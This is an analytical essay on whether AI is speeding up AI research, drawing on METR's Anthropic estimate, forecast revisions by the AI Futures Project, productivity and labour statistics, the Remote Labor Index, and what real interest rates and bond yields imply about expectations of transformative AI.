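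Surveys inside companies can also suffer from unclear questions. After Anthropic published its staff's average estimate of a fourfold productivity uplift, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what question staff had been given and how long they had spent answering it. It also asked Anthropic to state what its leaders believed, using a precise definition.

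### From more code to faster research

Companies can count code instead of asking people for their impressions. Anthropic reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what this implies for research, though others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusions.

Suppose a researcher used to spend half of their time on code and half on everything else, such as thinking and discussing results. A standard economic formula, called Cobb–Douglas, then gives

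research output = (code output)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

If code output rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of 8.

The formula makes an assumption about how easily code can replace other work. When coding speeds up, a researcher will spend the saved time on other work if that work is hard to replace with code, and will spend more time coding if it is easy to replace. Kwa calculated what an eightfold rise in code would mean in each case.

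| How easily code replaces other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Researcher's total speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| As in the formula above | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Very easily | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The speed-up per hour of coding varies more than fivefold, but the total speed-up barely changes. The amount of code written is therefore a better guide to research speed than programmers' estimates of how much faster they code, as long as the new code is as valuable as the old.

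The increase in code may overstate the increase in useful work. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for similar tasks when they could use AI. If AI lengthens Anthropic's code by the same factor, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more detailed model gives a researcher speed-up of 1.8 to 2.1 times. Researchers may also write programs that they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as Kwa's example from METR of a tool that draws diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on one another. AI can produce a great deal of such code without advancing research much.

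However, the calculation assumes that AI doesn't speed up the other half of the job. If AI makes that work 1.3 times faster, the total rises from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate for the effect of AI coding tools alone is about 2.5.

A 2.8-fold speed-up for researchers makes the company's research less than 2.8 times as fast, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Using weights that Greenblatt suggested, Kwa calculates that research becomes 1.77 times as fast. Eight times the code therefore means 2.8 times the work per researcher, but less than twice the speed of research. Doubling the speed of research would require a researcher speed-up of about 3.5 times.

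#### Working backwards from the result

Cotra supposes that overall progress has become twice as fast and works backward to how much AI must be helping researchers. Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better algorithms. If the two used to contribute equally and only algorithms have sped up, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast as before. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, it must be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

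Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast requires speeding up the researchers' work by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more help every month. Cotra's rough estimate of the required speed-up for now is 10 times.

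This is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, which Cotra finds surprising. But by the same arithmetic, Kwa's 2.8 implies overall progress only about 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as before. Kwa's figure is for April to June and Cotra's is for October, so both can be right only if AI's help to researchers more than tripled within a few months. That may have happened, but Kwa's estimate may also have been too low, or METR's figure may be too high or give AI too much of the credit.

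### How the AI Futures Project revised its forecast

METR's estimate severely tested the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the estimate implied AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the fastest version of the model, Daniel Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

A 4% chance is odds of 1 to 24. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reaching its conclusion if AI's contribution was 1.7 or more, and a 10% chance if it was smaller. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds become 6 to 24. The probability rises only to 20%, so anyone who fully believed the model should still have thought that METR was probably wrong.

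Nobody should fully believe such a model, though. A forecaster who had allowed for errors in the model and started at 15% would have ended at 51%. The size of the revision therefore depends on how much the forecaster trusted the model beforehand and how likely METR was to reach its conclusion by mistake. Readers have to guess the likelihood of such a mistake because METR can't publish its best evidence.

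In one of several approaches, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI's contribution reached about 1.7 in November 2026, which assumes the estimate is correct. They also extended simpler trends to the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers.

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Simulated futures that match METR's estimate | Median February 2027 |
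| Straight-line trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in uplift per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of research that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Trend in self-reported uplift | Mid-2028 |

(Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.)

Kokotajlo and his coauthors all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will more likely than not arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows AI down. In August, Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028.

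They were right to revise. But the methods share much of their evidence, most of it from Anthropic, so five similar dates count for much less than five independent forecasts. The February date is the least secure, because the method behind it discards more than 96% of the simulated futures even in the fastest version of the model, and the few that remain may match METR's number for the wrong reasons. Requiring the simulated futures to also match a smaller AI contribution of 1.2 in May gives a later date. They looked for the cause of the model's mistake but reached no strong conclusion.

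### Does faster progress mean full automation next year?

Doubling the pace halves the remaining time. If full automation was 14 years away at the old pace, it is now seven years away, in late 2033. A doubled pace would bring it next year only if it is already close or progress keeps speeding up.

Lifland and colleagues' straight-line trend in research taste suggests that transformative AI is already close, since it reaches the milestone in 2027 without any further acceleration. But METR's public evidence covers tasks that a computer can grade, and research taste is a matter of judgement. For example, public models designed new tests of AI for METR, but the tests were no use to its staff. Even if scores on computer-graded tasks rise twice as fast, that kind of judgement may improve much less.

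The case for further acceleration depends on a very short record. The forecasters put progress at 1.2 times the old pace in May and 1.7 times in November, so AI's contribution grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If that contribution grows by the same factor every six months, progress will be 9.6 times the old pace by November 2027. If it grows by the same amount, progress will be 2.7 times the old pace. Two uncertain measurements can't show which is right. The first would probably mean full automation within about a year, but the second wouldn't necessarily.

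Cotra shows that a simple extrapolation, in which each improvement in AI speeds up the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra also accounts for good ideas getting harder to find, which means AI must keep improving quickly just to maintain the faster pace. Perhaps the most important unknown is which effect is stronger.

Any part of research that AI can't do would also limit how much AI can speed up progress. If half of a researcher's work can't go any faster and nothing can replace it, even infinitely fast AI for the other half would only double the researcher's output. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against such a limit, but Anthropic redacted the details.

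Anthropic has shared a graph of how the proportion of its research and development tasks at each level of automation has changed. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from these data that Claude will lead internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But AI probably took over the easiest work first, and if what remains is much harder, AI's share of the work will rise more slowly as it approaches 100%.

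Informed people still disagree after seeing METR's report. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a conversation between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself beyond the level of any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gives about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Both think even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan.

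### Should the insiders' warnings have counted already?

Mowshowitz thinks that anyone who substantially revised their forecasts after METR's report should have done so earlier. People at Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that their private information pointed to rapid progress, so outsiders should have expected an evaluator who saw that information to find it alarming too.

This is correct to the extent that the finding was predictable. The best example is the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out about six weeks before Mowshowitz's article and estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The estimate was specific and public, and it contradicted the AI Futures Project's model almost as clearly as METR did. Forecasters who take company figures seriously had a reason to revise their forecasts in late September.

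General warnings deserve less weight. Someone at an AI company might warn of rapid progress because they have seen it, but also because they believe in their work or because the company is raising money. If such warnings had a 90% chance of appearing when progress was speeding up and a 60% chance when it wasn't, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5, enough to raise a 4% estimate to about 6%. METR's report was stronger evidence because METR had no shares to sell, examined the company's records and had expected a smaller effect.

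Mowshowitz made only minor changes after the report, having already made the major ones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project's new estimate, and warns that some people are now overreacting.

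## Why the economy may show little

METR's staff needed eleven weeks at Anthropic to estimate how fast the company's research was moving. Productivity and employment figures are much easier to get, and a technology that changed the economy as much as the industrial revolution did would eventually have to show up in them. In late 2026, the American figures look fairly ordinary.

### The latest figures

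Productivity is output per hour of work, so it should rise if AI lets people do more in the same time. In American businesses outside farming, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly rates vary a lot, so one high figure is weak evidence of a boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave 4.9% for the same quarter of 2025. Growth over a whole year is steadier, and the latest figure is 2.1%, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

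| | A year earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth over the year to the third quarter | 1.9% (first estimate) | 2.1% |
| Unemployment, November | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over, November | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Adults working or looking for work, November | 62.5% | 61.8% |

The employment figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Graduates do much of the office work that AI is best at, yet their unemployment fell. The overall fall in unemployment is less cheerful than it looks, though. About 900,000 fewer people were unemployed than a year earlier, but the same survey of households found no more people with jobs, because the labour force had shrunk by about a million. Retirements or lower immigration could explain that as easily as AI. (A separate survey of employers found that they had been adding 67,000 jobs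 a month on average, then cut 6,000 in November.)

Young workers may be an exception. *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data on 4.6 million workers in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is shrinking by more than 4% a year. *AI's productivity gains are years away* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Yale Budget Lab found no significant change in the mix of occupations, or in how long people from exposed occupations stay unemployed. Both findings can be true, because if companies hire fewer beginners but keep their existing staff, the national totals will hardly move for years.

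Syverson, in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, estimates that productivity grew about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown 2.2% a year since mid-2022. If the faster growth lasted a decade, output per person would be 7% higher than at the earlier rate. But it began before ChatGPT came out, while investment in AI was still small. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that the speedup probably has older causes and that AI's own effect on productivity has been small so far. Syverson leaves open the possibility that AI is now helping to sustain the faster growth.

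Comparing industries might settle this, since some use AI far more than others. Productivity growth has picked up more in the industries that use AI most, but Syverson can't rule out chance. Retail is an exception, because its productivity growth improved a lot even though it uses little AI. The relationship is more than twice as strong without retail, but excluding the one industry that doesn't fit can easily produce a false pattern.

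#### Growth from building

AI contributes much more to economic growth than to productivity. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) puts its share of growth at around a third, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* reports a similar claim from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Slok's figure measures spending on AI. A new data centre adds to national output in the year a company builds it, even if nobody ever uses it, so the spending is evidence of what companies expect from AI.

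Even the spending on AI can be hard to see in GDP. If a company imports $1 billion of chips, investment rises by $1 billion, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports, so GDP doesn't change. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note written at the US Federal Reserve, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) found that imports cancelled much of the boost in some quarters. They describe an economy that is still building AI, which has not yet had broad effects.

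### Revenue and the Remote Labor Index

Sales are more direct evidence that people find AI useful. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that OpenAI and Anthropic had combined sales running at $100 billion a year by July. Forecasters with strong track records had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. But AI companies can grow a great deal before they become a noticeable part of the economy. The American economy produces more than $30 trillion a year, so even if every customer were American, these sales would equal only about 0.3% of it.

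In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) measured what AI could do for paying customers. They gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was judged at least as good as the professional's. The best agent achieved this on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores on the index of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

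Economic value doesn't rise linearly with such scores. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, and trying AI first costs $20 for the AI and $100 for someone to check the result. If the AI fails, the client hires the freelancer anyway.

| AI's success rate | Average cost of trying AI first | Compared with $500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $608 | 22% more |
| 21% | $515 | 3% more |
| 41.3% | $414 | 17% less |

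At these made-up prices, trying AI first saves money only once its success rate reaches 24%. A test score could rise from 2.5% to 21% without giving a sensible client a reason to switch, but another rise of the same size would. AI may have become reliable enough to be worth buying for these projects only weeks ago, too recently to have affected the statistics in the table above.

### From ability to statistics

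*AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 were using AI by late 2024, a faster uptake than that of personal computers or the internet. Companies have been slower to use it heavily. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of executives that found adoption "widespread but shallow". The executives also thought AI had raised productivity by more than the measured gains.

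A company that buys AI still has to connect it to its own records and systems, and may have to persuade its staff. In one survey that Lichtenberg cites, more than 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools at least once in the past month and done the work by hand. Some may fear for their jobs, and others may have found that they got better results by hand, which would be a reason to doubt the tools.

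Even when staff use AI well and finish some tasks much faster, the company may produce little more. If programmers write code twice as fast but the same two people must approve every change, the code waits in a queue. To benefit, the company has to change how it approves code, and perhaps what it sells and whom it employs. *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'* (Lichtenberg, March 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found gains of about 30% in two uses of AI, but no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy.

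The changes take money as well as time. Goldman estimates that for each dollar companies spent on computer and telecoms hardware, they had to spend at least $1.70 on software, data and reorganisation. Companies are buying AI hardware faster than they bought computers at the same stage, but their spending on reorganisation seems to be growing more slowly than it did in the 1990s. Official statistics may miss some of this spending. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implies about $280 billion of such spending on AI in 2026.

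Finally, statisticians have to detect the gain. In many services, they infer output from revenue. If AI lets an accountant do the same work for half the price, revenue falls, and measured output falls too unless statisticians correctly adjust for the lower price. The US national accounts also have no separate line for AI. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, a paper from the agency that compiles the accounts, finds that AI raises productivity, but the result is weaker under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

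### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can make measured productivity fall before it rises. Economists call this the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a chart.

Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of output a year, or $10 million in total. It assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning its work around AI. The other 90 produce $9 million, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The redesign is a valuable asset, but standard accounts, which would have counted a new office building, usually leave it out.

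The next year, all 100 return to their usual work and produce $11.5 million, 15% more than before the redesign. Measured productivity rises by 28% in one year, which overstates the recovery because the previous year's $9 million was artificially low. Syverson and two coauthors found that for earlier technologies, the accounts could understate productivity for well over a decade.

The J-curve explains how real progress could coexist with flat figures, but it is not evidence that progress is happening. A company that wasted a year on a useless redesign would show the same dip, and we could tell the difference only by seeing whether a recovery followed.

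#### The computer precedent

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In July 2026 Elsie Peng of Goldman Sachs used the history of computers to estimate how long AI might take to affect productivity. Peng counted from 1981, when the personal computer went on sale, and found a slight drag on productivity for four years, then four more years without a clear effect. The last column applies the same delays to AI, starting with the launch of ChatGPT in 2022.

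| Stage | Years after launch | Computers | AI at the same pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight drag ends | 4 | 1985 | 2026 |
| Gains become statistically significant | 8 | 1989 | 2030 |
| Effect peaks at about 0.6 percentage points | 12 | 1993 | 2034 |
| Boom shows in national figures | 15 | 1996 | 2037 |

On this calendar, it is too early to expect visible effects on the economy. But the calendar depends heavily on the starting date. Businesses had used large computers since the 1950s, and counting from then would make the delay much longer. If the equivalent of the personal computer is an AI agent that can finish a piece of work, rather than a chatbot that can discuss it, the count should start around 2025 and every date in the last column moves three years later.

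The computer precedent also supports the case for transformative AI less than it seems to. Computers added about 0.6 percentage points to growth at their peak, and the boom of 1995 to 2004 raised productivity growth to nearly 3% a year before it faded. If AI's effects are late for the same reasons that computers' effects were, they might also turn out to be no larger.

### How many doublings until nobody can miss it

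Todd reports that people were using AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If each use saves a quarter of the time, the total saving is

5.7% × 25% = 1.4% of working time

If people use the time they save for equally productive work, output rises by about 1.4%, or about half a percentage point a year over the three years since ChatGPT's launch. The bureau's figure for year-over-year productivity growth changed by more than that in a single quarter, from 1.9% in the third quarter of 2025 to 2.8% in the fourth. An economist looking only at the national total could easily miss the whole effect of AI.

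Now suppose the share of tasks keeps doubling and each use still saves a quarter of the time.

| Doublings since the end of 2025 | Share of tasks | Working time saved | Added to yearly growth if doubling takes one year | If it takes two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 2.9% | 1.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 2 | 23% | 5.7% | 2.9 points | 1.4 points |
| 3 | 46% | 11.4% | 5.7 points | 2.9 points |
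| 4 | 91% | 22.8% | 11.4 points | 5.7 points |

The first doubling would add no more to productivity growth than the computer boom did, so people could still dispute whether AI was the cause. An extra 2.9 points would raise productivity growth from about 2% to about 5% a year, which would be very hard to explain without AI. That would happen during the second doubling, by the end of 2027, if each doubling takes a year, or during the third, between 2029 and 2031, if each takes two years. Todd's own forecast of 12% of tasks by 2027 amounts to roughly one doubling.

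The quarter is an assumption, and it matters as much as the share of tasks. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares two well-known forecasts that use the same formula but assume different inputs. Daron Acemoglu got a gain of about 0.7% over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got about that much per year.

The gain in this example is also limited, because saving a quarter of the time on every task in the economy would raise output by a third, once. That would be huge, but the industrial revolution multiplied output per person many times over. To be transformative, AI must do whole jobs or speed up invention, and the share of workers who use an AI assistant is weak evidence of either. If AI did 90% of the work in the same 5.7% of tasks, the saving would be 5.1%, even if no one else adopted it.

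### Perhaps the effects really are small

The lag would explain flat figures even if AI could already do a lot. But the figures would also be flat if AI could do much less than its test scores suggest, or if something else were holding the economy back.

In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. In their view, building useful products is slower than improving AI methods, and people and institutions change their habits more slowly still. They also think tests exaggerate what AI can do at work. An AI can pass the bar exam, for example, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions.

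They would expect flat productivity figures. The Remote Labor Index is harder for them to explain, because it uses work that clients paid for, and the best score rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months. Still, a freelance project comes with written instructions and ends when the client accepts the result, so, like METR's tasks, it is more clearly defined than most jobs.

Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI research until 1993, expects a similar delay for a more general reason. *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (Overcoming Bias) argues that steam, electricity and personal computers were all general-purpose technologies ("GPTs" in the title), with uses across the whole economy, and that each took decades to have a large effect because companies had to reorganise. Hanson thinks AI will do the same and that people can see this without following the technical details. He recommends watching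 GDP growth and the share of people in the workforce to find out whether he is wrong.

This is a good starting estimate, but in all the examples people had to reorganise work around the new technology at human speed, as they did when they redesigned factories around the steam engine. AI may not depend on people in this way. If it can do nearly all intellectual work, it could plan much of the reorganisation, write the software and train the staff. Hanson's argument is therefore strong if AI remains a tool and weaker if it becomes AGI. By not following the technical details, he also gives up the best way to tell which is coming.

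#### Rules, land and clinical trials

The economist Eli Dourado argues that the main obstacles in housing, energy, transport and health are not technological, so they would remain even if AI became very capable. Local rules limit where people can build, permitting delays hold up power lines, and the cost of a clinical trial has risen from about $10,000 per patient to $500,000, mostly because of problems within the industry. AI may transform the media, but they make up only about 2% of the world economy.

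Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, including seven for trials and approval. An AI that did all the other work instantly would cut the time from ten years to seven. It could help far more by finding drugs that are more likely to pass their trials, but patients would still have to take them and doctors would still have to wait for the results.

Dourado remembers watching an online video in 1998, at about one frame per second, and deciding that online video would never work. He was wrong about the technology, but he thinks he would have been right to predict only that online video would never contribute much to economic growth.

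Regulation can't be the whole explanation for today's figures. Information companies and professional services use AI more than almost any other industry, and much of their work needs no permit. If AI were already very useful and only rules held it back, the gap in productivity growth between these industries and the rest should be widening. Soto and colleagues find that productivity does grow faster in industries more exposed to AI, but that the gap has not clearly widened. So the lag, the limits of the AI itself, or both must also play a part.

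### Telling a delay from a limit

Flat national figures do little to help us choose between these explanations. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance that AI able to do most office jobs will exist by 2030. They think there is an 85% chance that productivity would look ordinary in 2026 if such AI will exist by 2030, and a 95% chance if it won't. Seeing ordinary figures would then lower their estimate only to about 18%. Todd, who thought AGI might well arrive by 2030, had said in advance that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while, so he isn't making an excuse after the fact.

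Other observations would separate the explanations much better.

| Where to look | If the effects are delayed | If AI's abilities are too narrow | If rules and physical limits hold output back |
|---|---|---|---|
| New companies built around AI | They outgrow older rivals with far fewer staff | They have no lasting advantage | They win only where they need few permits |
| Older companies that have reorganised | Their gains keep growing for years | Their gains stay small | Their gains stop at the step AI can't speed up |
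| Freelance work that AI passes in tests | Clients gradually switch to AI | Clients try AI and go back to people | Clients switch, but larger projects are no faster |
| Industries that use AI heavily | Their productivity pulls ahead | Their lead stays about the same | They pull ahead while housing and health don't |

New companies are probably the most useful place to look, because they have no old way of working to replace. If a law firm or an insurer founded in 2026 can't do better with AI than its established rivals, the need to reorganise is not what is holding AI back. AI companies are a poor test, since they would earn a lot from selling AI even if their customers gained little.

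Profit margins are less useful. Slok points out that from early 2023 to early 2026, margins rose from about 15% to 25% at the seven largest technology companies but stayed around 10% at other large companies. Those flat margins could mean that the other companies have gained nothing from AI, or that competition made them pass their savings on to customers.

The view that AI's economic effects are delayed also needs a deadline, because otherwise people could use it to explain flat figures indefinitely. Goldman's comparison suggests 2030 for the first clear gains. If people use AI for nearly half of all tasks by the end of 2031 and productivity growth is still 2%, anyone who expects large delayed effects should lose most of their confidence in that view. Forecasters who expect small effects should also say what would change their minds. Two consecutive years of 5% productivity growth would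 be a reasonable threshold.

### AI research could change first

Automating AI research requires almost none of the steps that slow down the rest of the economy. An AI company can use a new model on the day it is ready. Its staff know how the model works and built the company's systems themselves, and they need no permit to run an experiment on the company's own computers.

The effect on national statistics would be tiny. Suppose the leading companies employ 10,000 researchers between them, about one in every 16,000 American workers. If AI made each of them ten times as productive, the employment figures would not change. The gain would probably not show up in national accounts either, because statisticians usually value a company's in-house research by what it costs. Researchers who discovered ten times as much on the same salaries would appear to have produced the same amount.

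Revenue could even be misleading. A company that thought it was close to automating its research might shift computing power from serving customers to research, and its sales would then grow more slowly just as its research sped up.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues classify generative AI as both a general-purpose technology and an invention that improves the process of inventing. Past general-purpose technologies mostly had to spread through the economy before they changed much. A technology that improves itself could become far more capable before it spreads, so the version that companies eventually reorganise around might be much better than today's.

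An Automated Coder could therefore exist for months or years before productivity figures moved, so flat figures are very weak evidence that one won't arrive soon. They are better evidence about how soon the economy will change, because factories, building permits and clinical trials would still take time after AI research had sped up. People who followed Hanson's advice to watch GDP and the workforce would get some warning of those later changes, but no warning that AI had begun to do its own research.

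## What interest rates and share prices imply

Output and employment figures describe what has already happened, but bond and share prices depend on what investors expect, so these prices could move long before AI changed the economy. At the start of 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that the most useful price to watch is the long-term real interest rate, what lenders earn each year after inflation. If investors thought transformative AI was near, the rate should have been high. It was low, so either transformative AI was far off or investors were making an enormous mistake.

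### Rich soon or dead soon

A person who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save, because extra money will matter less to them then than it does now. A person who expects humanity to die out has even less reason. If many people expect either, fewer of them will lend and more will want to borrow, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate. In its simplest form, the argument is

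real rate = impatience + θ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

Impatience is the yearly return people would want for waiting even if they didn't expect to get richer. Expected growth is how much people expect their consumption to grow each year. Theta (θ) measures how fast extra money loses value to a person as they grow richer. If θ is 1, someone twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much, and if it is 2, a quarter as much. The last term compensates lenders for the chance that nobody will be alive to collect.

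With impatience at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that goes well, gives a rate of 31%. A 2% yearly risk of extinction adds two percentage points to either rate.

Because the timing and outcome of transformative AI are uncertain, another model includes some chance of it arriving each year. When it arrives in this model, there is a 15% chance that everyone dies and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%.

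| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

These results can be approximated by adding the yearly chance that transformative AI arrives to the interest rate that would otherwise hold. A 50% chance over five years, for example, is about 13% a year. This works because money that arrives after transformative AI is worth almost nothing to a lender, who will be either dead or already very rich. Whether AI goes well or badly hardly affects the rate, since changing the chance of extinction from 0 to 100% raised the modelled rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

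The last two rows assume that if AI doesn't arrive by the date given, it remains just as likely to arrive in every later year. An investor might instead think transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving soon and otherwise won't arrive for many decades. For that investor, a 30-year bond would lose at most half its value, or about 2.3 points a year over 30 years. With a 20% chance, the loss would be at most 0.7 points a year. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of a transformation soon, but they don't rule out that investors give it a serious chance.

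### What rates have done

The academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), tested whether real rates rise with expected growth. It used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, and forecasts from professional economists. When expected growth was one percentage point higher, the real rate on these bonds was about 0.6 points higher. Comparing changes over time gave an average of about 0.5, which can serve as an estimate of θ. Growth of 30% would then imply a real rate of about 16% instead of 31%, still far above any real rate in their data, none of which exceeded 5%.

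The relationship is loose, though. Expected growth explained about a quarter of the variation in the sample of inflation-linked bonds, and only 1% in a larger sample where the real rate had to be estimated.

There is less evidence on extinction. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings fit the theory, but they concern individual deaths rather than extinction. Studies of the Cold War might have been a closer comparison, but the accounts of them conflict. The forum post reports that people who feared nuclear war saved less, while the academic version mostly reports that they saved more.

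Real rates have risen since the original argument. The American 30-year rate rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.73% in mid-May 2026, according to ConvexTrade's *30Y Real Yield (TIPS) in 2026* (2026). The ten-year rate, also 1.6% at the end of 2022, was 2.36% in July 2026, according to YCharts' *10 Year Real Treasury Rate* (2026), and 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

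The 30-year rate has risen by 1.1 points, exactly the rise the model gives for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. But the model also gives a rate of 2.8% when there is no chance of transformative AI, which is about where the rate was in May. Chow and colleagues consider changes in the rate more informative than its level, because simple models like theirs are known to overstate the level. That favours the 20% estimate, provided that AI caused the rise.

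Expectations of transformative AI probably didn't cause much of the rise in long-term interest rates. National Mortgage News' *Global bond slump sends long-term borrowing costs to highest in decades* (2026) attributed the August highs to fears that geopolitical turmoil would bring supply shocks and inflation. In September, CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* described investors worrying about inflation and about the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, raising rates in response. Short-term rates are high too. If investors expected growth to take off in the 2030s, long-term rates should be well above short-term ones, but in early December the two-year rate was only 0.21 percentage points below the ten-year rate, before adjusting for inflation.

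Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the real interest rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed, which has risen about one percentage point since 2020. In the three days around each major AI release, the rate fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government deficits accounted for perhaps a fifth of the rise, and the rest remains unexplained. Investors could also have changed their minds about AI gradually between releases, which this method would miss.

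Today's real interest rates are low even for an ordinary productivity boom. In *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, Klein (2026) uses the boom of the 1990s to argue that real rates should be higher than they are if AI is about to bring another.

### Bond yields around model releases

A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys the bond at today's price. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how yields on American government bonds changed around 15 releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. It compares yields 15 trading days before each release with yields 15 trading days after, then repeats the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates.

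Yield movements around the releases were ordinary in size but mostly downward. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average, and only 2 to 3% of the random sets showed a change that extreme. The researchers had expected unusually large movements in both directions, since some releases would impress investors and others would disappoint them.

The current version, Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. It also uses Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast date for AGI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. The fall in yields was statistically significant only for those 17 releases.

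Yields fell when AI seemed to be arriving sooner, the opposite of what the formula predicts. In the simplest model, this would mean that the average release lowered the annual growth investors expected by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance they saw of an extreme outcome (extinction or the end of scarcity) by about 0.1 percentage points. It is hard to see why repeated news of faster AI progress would make investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome less likely.

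Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. AI's profits may go mainly to wealthy households, which save a lot and buy safe bonds. Or AI may improve the government's finances, so lenders worry less about being repaid. Christensen and Rudebusch describe a disagreement at the Federal Reserve that suggests another explanation. Michael Barr, one of the Fed's governors, thinks AI will raise the natural level of interest rates, but its chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks AI will hold down inflation, which would allow lower rates. Investors who expect Warsh to act on this view might buy bonds when AI improves. Around the 17 good-news releases, yields on inflation-linked bonds did fall most at short maturities, where the central bank has the most influence.

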